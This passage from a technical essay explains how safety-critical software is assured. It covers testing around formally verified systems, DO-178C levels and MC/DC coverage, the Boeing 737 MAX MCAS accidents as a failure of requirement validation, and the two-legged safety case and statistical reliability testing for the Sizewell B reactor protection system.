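Fonseca and colleagues argue that the proved parts held up because two things must go wrong before a proved component violates its specification. A programmer must make a mistake, and the specification or the tools must have a flaw that hides that particular mistake. In ordinary code, such as the shim layer that each of the three projects had written for itself, the programmer's mistake is enough.

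This suggests using tests where the proof gives no protection. The team built a toolkit that does so in several ways:

- It runs the shim layer without the proved code and checks the properties that the proof assumes, while simulating network and disk faults.
- It disables random pieces of the proved program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement.
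- It gives the proof tools deliberately wrong programs to make sure that they reject them.

The second method took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover IronFleet's missing requirement, depending on which function the researchers applied it to. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the memory crash, the interrupted verifier and a badly written check in one of Chapar's example clients. The researchers built the toolkit after finding the bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do on a system nobody had examined.

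The specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools, the targets for testing, typically came to only a few hundred lines, compared with tens of thousands for each whole system. Even a proof with gaps can therefore make testing more productive, because testers can concentrate on the assumptions it lists.

None of this shows that proof is the best use of a project's money. In a mailing-list discussion of the distributed-systems study, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, because the teams whose systems had the 12 protocol bugs had not necessarily made a comparable effort to get their protocols right.

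This criticism applies less to the compiler study, because the researchers ran the same tool on all the compilers and some of those compared with CompCert came from strong, well-established teams. But the study did not measure how much each compiler cost to develop, and CompCert handles only part of the language. For an aircraft manufacturer, the cost also depends on how many required tests a regulator will let a proof replace.

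## Airborne software standards and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators judge most airliner software against *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, or DO-178C. It specifies the evidence developers must gather from reviews, analysis and testing, and a supplement, DO-333, covers using proofs in place of some tests. How much evidence a program needs depends on an earlier judgement of how dangerous its failure would be. On the Boeing 737 MAX, that judgement rested on assumptions about pilots that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

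### Levels and objectives

The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote DO-178C together. *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015) records that it came out in December 2011 and that regulators recognised it in 2013. It replaced DO-178B without making approval harder. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee thought the old version already balanced effort against confidence, and wanted to revise it "without raising the bar".

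Before a team applies DO-178C, two companion guides apply. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers methods of safety assessment. Engineers start with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they list the aircraft's functions and classify the ways each could fail. This classification determines the assurance level for each system, and then for the software inside it. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* describes this order for ARP4754B, the current edition. The level is an input to DO-178C, so a team can follow the standard perfectly even if the level is wrong.

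The level determines which *objectives* the developer has to meet. An objective is a result, such as showing that the code complies with the design, and the developer has some freedom in how to achieve it. EASA, the European regulator, states in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that an applicant using DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The coverage requirements come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which covers DO-178B, but the requirements are the same in DO-178C.

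| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | As for B, plus the separate effect of each condition |

(Level E has no objectives. Another common count of the independent objectives gives 2, 5, 18 and 30, which is three lower at every level.)

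Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. Level D requires the developer to test only the high-level requirements, while level C adds tests of the detailed design. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives require independent checks. One of the two new objectives is the strictest coverage measure. The other concerns compiler-generated machine code that nobody can trace to a line of source code. Such code matters because tests that execute every source statement may execute 75 per cent or less of the compiled statements, according to one estimate that Hayhurst and colleagues cite.

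Rapita Systems classifies 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives as verification objectives in *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. None of the 71 requires a measured failure rate.

### The order of the work

For the overspeed program from the jet engine example, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Plans.** The team writes down how it will develop and check the software, and seeks the regulator's agreement.
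2. **High-level requirements.** Engineers state what the program must do, such as commanding the valve to close when the speed stays above 108 per cent for 20 milliseconds.
3. **Design.** They divide the program into components and write low-level requirements, from which a programmer can work directly. One might be to add 1 to a counter at each reading above the limit and reset it to zero at any other reading.
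4. **Code.** Programmers write the code, compile it and load it onto the target computer, the one that will fly.
5. **Reviews and analyses.** Reviewers compare the high-level requirements with what the system needs, the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the low-level ones. They do this as each item appears.
6. **Tests.** Testers write tests from both sets of requirements. Some use normal inputs, and others check robustness, for example with a sensor reading that is physically impossible.
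7. **Coverage analysis.** The team checks that every requirement has adequate tests. Only then does it measure which parts of the code those tests executed.

Testers work from the requirements because someone who reads the code to decide what the correct output should be will tend to accept whatever the code does. Tests written from the code also can't reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, since there is no code for it.

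Requirements can be incomplete too. Design choices create behaviour that no higher-level requirement specifies, like the counter's reset in this example. DO-178C calls the requirements for such behaviour *derived requirements*, and the team must send them to the people doing the safety assessment, in case they introduce a new hazard. If the team doesn't write one down, it will probably go untested. Measuring which code the tests execute is one way to find such gaps.

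### Four tests out of eight

Suppose the valve should close if the protection is armed (A) and either of two sensors reads too high (B or C). The whole expression, "A and (B or C)", is a *decision*, and A, B and C are its *conditions*. Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

| Test | A: armed | B: sensor 1 high | C: sensor 2 high | Valve closes | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
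| 1 | True | True | True | Yes | |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes | ✓ |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes | ✓ |
| 4 | True | False | False | No | ✓ |
| 5 | False | True | True | No | |
| 6 | False | True | False | No | ✓ |
| 7 | False | False | True | No | |
| 8 | False | False | False | No | |

Level B requires *decision coverage*, which means the valve must close in at least one test and stay open in at least one other. Tests 2 and 6 are enough, but a program that checked only A and ignored both sensors would pass both tests.

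Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone changes the decision. Tests 2 and 6 do so for A, because they differ only in A and give different results. Tests 2 and 4 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 are therefore enough.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical,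 but advises engineers to first try rewriting the requirement to avoid such a combination of conditions.

Running only the four chosen tests can miss an error. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two sensors reads too high. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and a coverage tool would report 100 per cent. Only test 1, which was not chosen, reveals the error. In that test both sensors read too high, as expected in a real overspeed, and the faulty program would leave the valve open. A tester working from the requirement would probably include that case, but 100 per cent coverage does not require it.

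### What a coverage figure means

Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as "a measure, not a method or a test", and object to the phrase "MC/DC testing". Coverage shows how thoroughly the requirements-based tests have exercised the code. If some code never ran during those tests, the team has to find out why. If a test is missing, someone writes one from the requirements. A requirement may also be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need removing. Other code is deliberately included but inactive in this version of the aircraft, and the developer must show that it cannot run by accident.

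This is useful because tests of the intended functions provide little evidence about unintended ones. If the tests show that the program meets all its requirements, and coverage shows that those tests exercised all the code, the program is less likely to contain an unintended function.

None of this shows that the program gives correct answers on other inputs. The number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 presumably ran in every test of the alignment routine, with values small enough to fit, so a coverage tool would have marked it as covered.

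The figure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. According to *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014), the avionics industry uses MC/DC as an exit criterion when testing highly critical software, so it helps to decide when testing can stop. Suppose the programmer splits the valve decision in two, first storing "B or C" as D and then evaluating "A and D". Tests 2, 4 and 7 now provide MC/DC for both short decisions. But sensor 2 reads high only in test 7, when the protection isn't armed, so no test shows that sensor 2 can close the valve. (For a neural network, which runs much the same instructions on every input, coverage means even less, and Europe's assurance process for machine learning has to look for other evidence.)

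### Proofs in place of tests

DO-333, which came out alongside DO-178C, lets a developer meet some verification objectives by *formal analysis*, which includes mathematical proof. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. The developer must also state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

Formal analysis can replace many reviews, as well as tests that compare the program with its requirements. It is easiest to use in place of *unit tests*, which check one small piece of code against its low-level requirements. For the overspeed counter, an engineer could write a precondition that the counter starts between 0 and 20, and a postcondition that it ends at 0 after a normal reading and otherwise rises by 1 until it reaches 20. A proof would show that the postcondition holds for every value that satisfies the precondition, while a unit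 test checks only a few.

If engineers prove something about the source code, they must also show that it remains true of the compiled program. Fewer tests leave less for a coverage tool to measure, so DO-333 instead requires the developer to show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no dead code or unintended data flow.

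Some tests must still run on the target computer. A proof relies on a description of the processor and its surroundings, and running the software on the real hardware checks whether that description is right. These tests are meant to catch faults such as CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC processor and Verdi's crashes when memory ran out.

Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs before DO-333 existed. For part of the critical software on the A380, its engineers wrote the low-level requirements of individual functions in logical form and proved that the code met them using Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission. They reported that these *unit proofs* could replace unit tests in an industrial project, while testing of the integrated software continued. Because this is the company's own account of a method it had chosen, it is good evidence that the method is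 practical but weaker evidence that it saves money.

Unit proofs and unit tests both assume the requirement is correct. On the 737 MAX, the requirements for one function allowed it to act on a false reading.

### A function that trusted one sensor

The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, is a version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its engines have larger fans than the previous version's and sit in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, it made aerodynamic changes and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

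If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one.

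This section relies mostly on two official reviews from autumn 2019. They are *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Both used preliminary accident reports, so they are better evidence of how Boeing and the FAA approved the aircraft than of what happened in the cockpits.

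On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but MCAS started again, and it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died.

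The previous crew of the same aircraft had faced the same fault and survived. After several nose-down commands, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew also appears to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. According to the flight data, the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

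### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Its functional hazard assessment classified this failure as "major" in the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres in ordinary flying), even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A major failure reduces the crew's control or increases its workload, but should not destroy the aircraft.

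Boeing reached this classification partly by having pilots experience the failure in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess the pilots' response whatever the underlying cause.

But the cause changes what a crew sees and hears. A false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the control column and triggers airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so its pilots faced one clear symptom, while airline crews had to pick it out from several others. The safety analysis that the NTSB reviewed also left out these effects.

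Another analysis had examined combinations of failures across the whole aircraft, including the angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it covered only the worst case for those sensors, in which one was lost and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already regarded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore left out the milder and more likely case of one false reading, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

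The panel also questioned some of the arithmetic. For one MCAS failure that Boeing classified as "hazardous", the probability limit was 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, its figure for the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ was low enough. The panel thought the guidance gave the 10⁻³ figure for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation. The multiplication also assumes that the failure will not itself take the aircraft into that part of the envelope.

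### Revision C and the low-speed change

The first version of MCAS dealt with high-speed turns and resembled a function on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, so Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new. Flight tests then showed that the plane handled poorly near the stall at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, called the original version "relatively benign" and said that it became a much more aggressive system.

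Boeing analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case. The NTSB reports that pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change and left its classification unchanged. Both accounts can be true if the simulator sessions confirmed the classification but nobody revised the wider analysis.

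Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A, an earlier edition of the development guide, but applied it only to the parts of the aircraft it had changed. The certification rules allow this. Alp lists past findings of compliance among the accepted ways to show that a design meets the regulations, and the rule for modified aircraft lets a manufacturer exclude unaffected areas. The panel found that Boeing had followed this rule, but that the rule did not require an analysis of every interaction at the level of the whole aircraft. For instance, a false reading from the existing sensors now had new consequences.

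The FAA was poorly placed to notice. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

### Four seconds

The classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it quickly. For all its aircraft models, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, need no exceptional skill to counter it, retrim immediately, and follow memorised procedures.

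The panel traced the expected reaction time to FAA guidance for flight tests, which often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The first command on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, long enough to move the stabiliser more than twice as far.

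A required test of how the aircraft handled when out of trim had a similar limitation. It covered 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, or three seconds at the ordinary trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the ordinary rate.

The guidance specifies how long test pilots should wait before reacting to a fault they know is coming. The panel found no study to support using it for airline crews, and traced the three-second figure to decades-old guidance from a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

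Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. If the crew restores it only partly, the errors add up. For example, if each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2, the aircraft is 2 degrees out of trim after four activations, even though the pilot has responded every time.

These assumptions were hard for others to see. Boeing recorded them in internal "coordination sheets", separate from the database that held many of the requirements. The panel saw no obvious way for a design change to prompt anyone to reconsider them. Pilots knew even less, because a description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual in early 2016, around the time of the low-speed change.

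### Design, testing or validation?

This can reasonably be called a design failure. In its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as its second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS did not compare sensors and had no suitable limit on its authority. The panel also concluded that Boeing had not followed its own instructions for safe design, which put removing a hazard ahead of relying on pilots to deal with it.

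Engineers accept a weak design when they think its failure is tolerable. Standards require much less protection against a "major" hazard than against a catastrophic one, and the "major" classification here assumed that the crew would respond promptly. If that assumption had been right, relying on a single sensor would have been easier to defend.

Testing as DO-178C defines it would not have revealed the problem. Neither review attributed the accidents to code that departed from its requirements. Under those requirements, MCAS was supposed to push the nose down when it received the false reading of 74.5 degrees. Requirements-based tests would therefore have passed, even with full MC/DC, and a proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded. Developing the function at level A would have helped only if one of the additional checks had led someone to question the requirement.

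The 737 MAX case is therefore best described as a failure of validation, because nobody had established that the requirements were right for a real crew dealing with a real sensor fault. Boeing did run a validation test in the simulator, but it reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. Starliner's testers had a similar problem because their emulator contained the same error they needed to find.

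The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, though its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Boeing's defence still deserves some weight, because its assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance that had served airlines well for decades, and the earlier Lion Air crew did reach the right switches. The FAA shared the mistake, so the NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the regulator. They included reassessing other airliners for the same assumption, considering every alert that could accompany a failure, and developing validated methods for predicting how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out the lack of such methods in 2002.

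A better simulator test would have needed the faulty sensor, all the alerts and ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming, because Boeing's test pilots were not typical of the people who would fly the aircraft. It might also have needed a better simulator, because panel members who tried Boeing's found that its hand-operated trim wheel lacked realistic forces. A crew that uses the cutout switches depends on that wheel, which can become very hard to turn at high speed.

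Even then, the test could have missed the problem. If one crew in three would lose control, the chance that ten crews would all cope is about 2 per cent, so ten sessions would very probably have exposed the problem. But if only one crew in twenty would, the chance is about 60 per cent, and the test would more likely than not have ended in a pass. The panel asked for robustness tests in which pilots don't do what the designers assumed, which avoids having to estimate how often that happens. It also asked for designs that depend less on pilots. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and responds only once to each high reading, so one false reading should no longer lead to repeated nose-down commands.

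## The Sizewell B reactor protection software

British nuclear regulators attach a probability of failure to a computer that protects a reactor, whereas aviation regulators do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. The nuclear regulators want two separate bodies of evidence before they accept the figure. They worked out much of this approach in the early 1990s for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast and the first in Britain with a computerised primary safety system.

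### Two protection systems

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure. If they go outside safe limits, it *trips* the reactor by dropping in control rods that stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, initially about 5 per cent of full thermal power, or 174 megawatts at Sizewell B, according to TU Dortmund's *Fallstudien* (2024), so the system must also keep the reactor safe after the trip. Engineers call each event that requires the system to act a *demand*, and judge the system by its *probability of failure on demand*.

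Sizewell B has two reactor protection systems. The primary one has four computerised channels and acts when two of them agree. The secondary one uses directly wired switches and no computer. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, while the secondary system covers the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

Together, the primary and secondary protection systems had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the current guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the usual split as 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and a stricter 1 in 10,000 for the simpler secondary system.

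All four channels ran the same program, so one fault could disable them together, as on Ariane 5. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society objected to relying on every item in a program of 100,000 lines and suggested upgrading the wired system. It also reported that the government's nuclear safety advisers thought such a complex program would contain some undetected design faults, and that the secondary system might not provide enough backup.

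### The two legs

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, developed a "special case procedure" because its usual methods for judging reliability suited pumps and valves but not complex software. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains the procedure from the regulator's side. In 1991 a minister summarised the inspectorate's demands as excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, could not use the software until it had met these demands.

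ONR now groups this evidence into two "legs". *Production excellence* means showing that the supplier developed the system well, from the first specification to the installed equipment. *Independent confidence-building* means that people outside the supplier examine the finished system, preferably with different methods.

The division between the legs is not the division between design assurance and testing, because each leg contains both:

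| | Production excellence | Independent confidence-building |
|---|---|---|
| Design assurance | Recognised software standards, quality management, checks at each phase | Analysis of the final code, checks of the specification and the production process |
| Testing | Tests of every function before installation, then tests with the plant | Statistical tests of the final system, review of the supplier's test programme |

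The two legs differ in who does the work and when. The independent team normally starts after the supplier has finished its own checks, so the faults it finds are ones that the supplier missed. If there are many, ONR therefore requires the company to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent work on the corrected system.

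A strong leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the production leg has a gap, the company must do extra work to address it, and can't also count that work as independent confidence-building. For example, it could analyse the code for both legs, but would need a different tool for each.

The approach has since spread to much smaller equipment. EDF Energy (2024) applies it to bought-in devices that contain software. The independent evidence for these devices may include commissioning tests, records of previous use and code analysis. The analysis is often the difficult part because the manufacturer has to agree to hand over its source code.

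ONR sets a surprisingly low threshold for when a company should justify a reliability claim. The company should provide a robust justification if it claims that a computer-based system fails less often than about 3 times in 10 demands.

### Reading the code and running the system

Programmers wrote most of the primary system's software in PL/M-86, an Intel language, under coding rules meant to keep it easy to understand. The software also checked itself as it ran, for instance by testing whether inputs were within their expected range.

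For the independent leg, analysts examined the source code with MALPAS, a tool that can compare a program mathematically with its specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which was "retrospective" because it came after the programming.

Tools of this kind could handle only part of a programming language, as Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) point out in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group. Analysts often had to translate a program before analysing it, which took time and could introduce errors. The tools also worked poorly on programs that do several things at once.

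Analysing source code does not check the machine code stored in memory chips, which the reactor depends on. A compiler fault like those Csmith exposed could make the two differ. Two Nuclear Electric engineers therefore worked on demonstrating that the chips' contents matched the source code, in a 1992 paper that Ward cites. ONR still expects this kind of check for the most critical systems, and suggests translating the machine code back into a form that someone can compare with the specification.

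The MALPAS method remained in use after the Sizewell B project. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reported that Atkins, an engineering company with exclusive rights to the tool, later won the contract to verify protection software for the new reactors at Hinkley Point C.

Nuclear Electric also planned a large programme of tests for the second half of 1992, using a representative set of the equipment (Tooley and Stokes, 1992, *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*). A test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates supplied the inputs in place of a reactor. Each test took about five minutes on average.

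### How many tests are enough?

Littlewood and colleagues argue that software can be given a probability of failure, even though a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time. The probability reflects uncertainty about the inputs, because nobody knows exactly what state the reactor will be in at the next demand, or which of the untried inputs would trigger a fault.

Suppose each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others. One demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n demands all succeed with probability

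(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, testers need enough clean tests that a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, and so

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p.

The table shows what this requires if one set of equipment runs five-minute tests day and night.

| Claimed limit on failures | Tests needed without a failure | Time needed |
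|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

The 99 per cent figure reflects how rarely a bad system would pass the tests. It isn't the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the tests.

A lower confidence level requires far fewer tests. ONR accepts "best estimate" figures at 50 per cent confidence for modelling the risk of a whole plant, and at that level about 7,000 failure-free tests are enough to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. To justify the protection system itself, ONR wants 95 to 99 per cent confidence.

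The calculation assumes no failures. If the system fails test 40,000, the engineers must correct it and test the new version. Only the old version passed the earlier 39,999 tests, and a correction can introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would restart the count.

### The figure for Sizewell B

In 1991 the inspectorate thought about 1 in 10,000 was the best anyone could claim for protection software, and only if the software fully satisfied the special case procedure. It did not think the available techniques could justify 1 in 100,000. ONR's limit for a single computer-based safety system is still 1 in 10,000.

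The final safety case relied on the primary system for only 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues explain that evidence about software is uncertain, so a company should aim to demonstrate more than the plant needs. If the case for 1 in 10,000 turns out weaker than it looked, the plant may still be safe enough at 1 in 1,000.

Neither figure was measured directly. According to the study group's description of the British approach, no test programme had yet proved good enough to establish a system's reliability numerically. The safety case therefore relied mainly on the standards, reviews and code analysis. ONR takes much the same position today. It highly recommends statistical testing, but as support for a case based mainly on other methods.

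Researchers at the University of Bristol, whose work the nuclear industry largely funded, give testing a more central role. They argue that their statistical testing method produces a scientifically defensible estimate because it is based on observing what the software does. Unlike a review, the method can provide a number with a stated level of confidence. Whether that number applies to the reactor depends on how realistic the tests are.

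Operating experience since then can't settle the matter either. Sizewell B has generated electricity since February 1995, and ONR (2025) has assessed the safety review for its next ten years. If the protection system had faced one real demand a year and responded correctly to all 30, that would show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about one in seven demands.

### One failure in a billion hours

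A protection system is comparatively easy to test because it rarely has to act. If it had to act once a year, 46,050 simulated demands would represent 46,050 years of operation, and testers could run them in 160 days. A flight control system works continuously, so an hour of realistic testing usually represents only an hour of flight.

For continuous operation, engineers use a failure rate λ per hour. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.01 gives t ≈ 4.6/λ. For one failure in a billion hours, the test would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure. That is about 525,000 years for one copy of the system, or more than 52 years for 10,000 copies running at once. (Testing cars for rare accidents runs into the same problem, with miles in place of hours.)

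Butler and Finelli worked through this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take 10 billion hours on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini recognised the same limit in a paper that year, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

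Engineers could instead fit a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as they fix faults, and extrapolate from it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The curve might not hold that far, since the data covered only the first six faults.

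Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept more modest reliability requirements for software or give up on measuring its reliability by experiment. British nuclear regulators largely accepted more modest requirements, while aviation largely gave up on such measurement. More modest requirements suit a reactor because shutting it down is usually safe and a second, simple system can do it, whereas an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

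### Why the backup has no computer

The figure of 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B came from multiplying the failure probabilities of its two protection systems, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. As with the engine's overspeed protection, multiplying is valid only if the two systems fail independently. The obvious alternative to a wired backup was a second computer with different software written by a different team.

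Butler and Finelli explain why this would have been hard to justify. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, evidently because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Testing the combined system doesn't solve this, because joint failures may be too rare to observe. Suppose three programs take a majority vote and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing none.

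Littlewood and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. By that rule, a computerised backup would have reduced Sizewell B's probability of failure from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times higher than the target.

There was no proof that the wired system was independent either. The argument for it was that a simple enough design can be free of some kinds of fault, such as mistakes in complicated calculations. ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question and normally expects a simple hardware backup when the target is stricter than 1 in 10,000. It recently welcomed such a system in the design of the Rolls-Royce small reactor, noting that the wired protection has a higher safety class than the computerised protection.

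### Combining design and test evidence

The 4.6/p formula leaves out everything engineers know about how the supplier wrote the software. Engineers can include this knowledge by using Bayes' rule. They first express the design evidence as a *prior*, the probability they would give before seeing any test results, and then use the results to update it.

Suppose the code analysis and reviews justify a 90 per cent chance that the program has no faults. If it does have a fault, suppose the fault makes it fail with probability q on each demand. After n clean tests, the chance that the fault exists is

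0.1(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ].

If the software passes 4,600 tests without failing, the probability that it contains a fault causing failure on 1 demand in 1,000 falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because such a fault would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden. The probability of a fault that affects 1 demand in 100,000 falls only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent, because that fault would have stayed hidden about 95 per cent of the time.

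The chance of failure on the next demand is the probability that the fault exists multiplied by q, which is roughly one in a million in both cases. The second result is less serious than it looks because a fault that would probably survive testing seldom causes a failure. The worst case is in between, when the fault causes a failure on about 1 demand in 4,400. Such a fault would survive 4,600 tests fairly often and could still do harm afterwards. Even then, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 117,000.

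The same 4,600 tests on their own support a claim of only 1 in 1,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other a limit at 99 per cent confidence, but the design evidence clearly makes a large difference. Neither kind of evidence can simply replace the other, because the design evidence shows that the software is unlikely to contain any fault, while the tests show that any remaining fault is unlikely to cause frequent failures.

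### Do the tests resemble real demands?

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the reactor's actual operation. ONR wants testers to choose demands at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service. Each test must also start with the system in the same state, so that one result cannot affect another.

A small mistake in the proportions can invalidate the result. Suppose the software always fails on one kind of demand, which makes up 1 in 1,000 real demands but only 1 in 100,000 tests because the engineers thought it was rarer. The software would still pass all 4,600 tests about 95 per cent of the time, and the testers would then report 99 per cent confidence that it meets a limit it narrowly misses.

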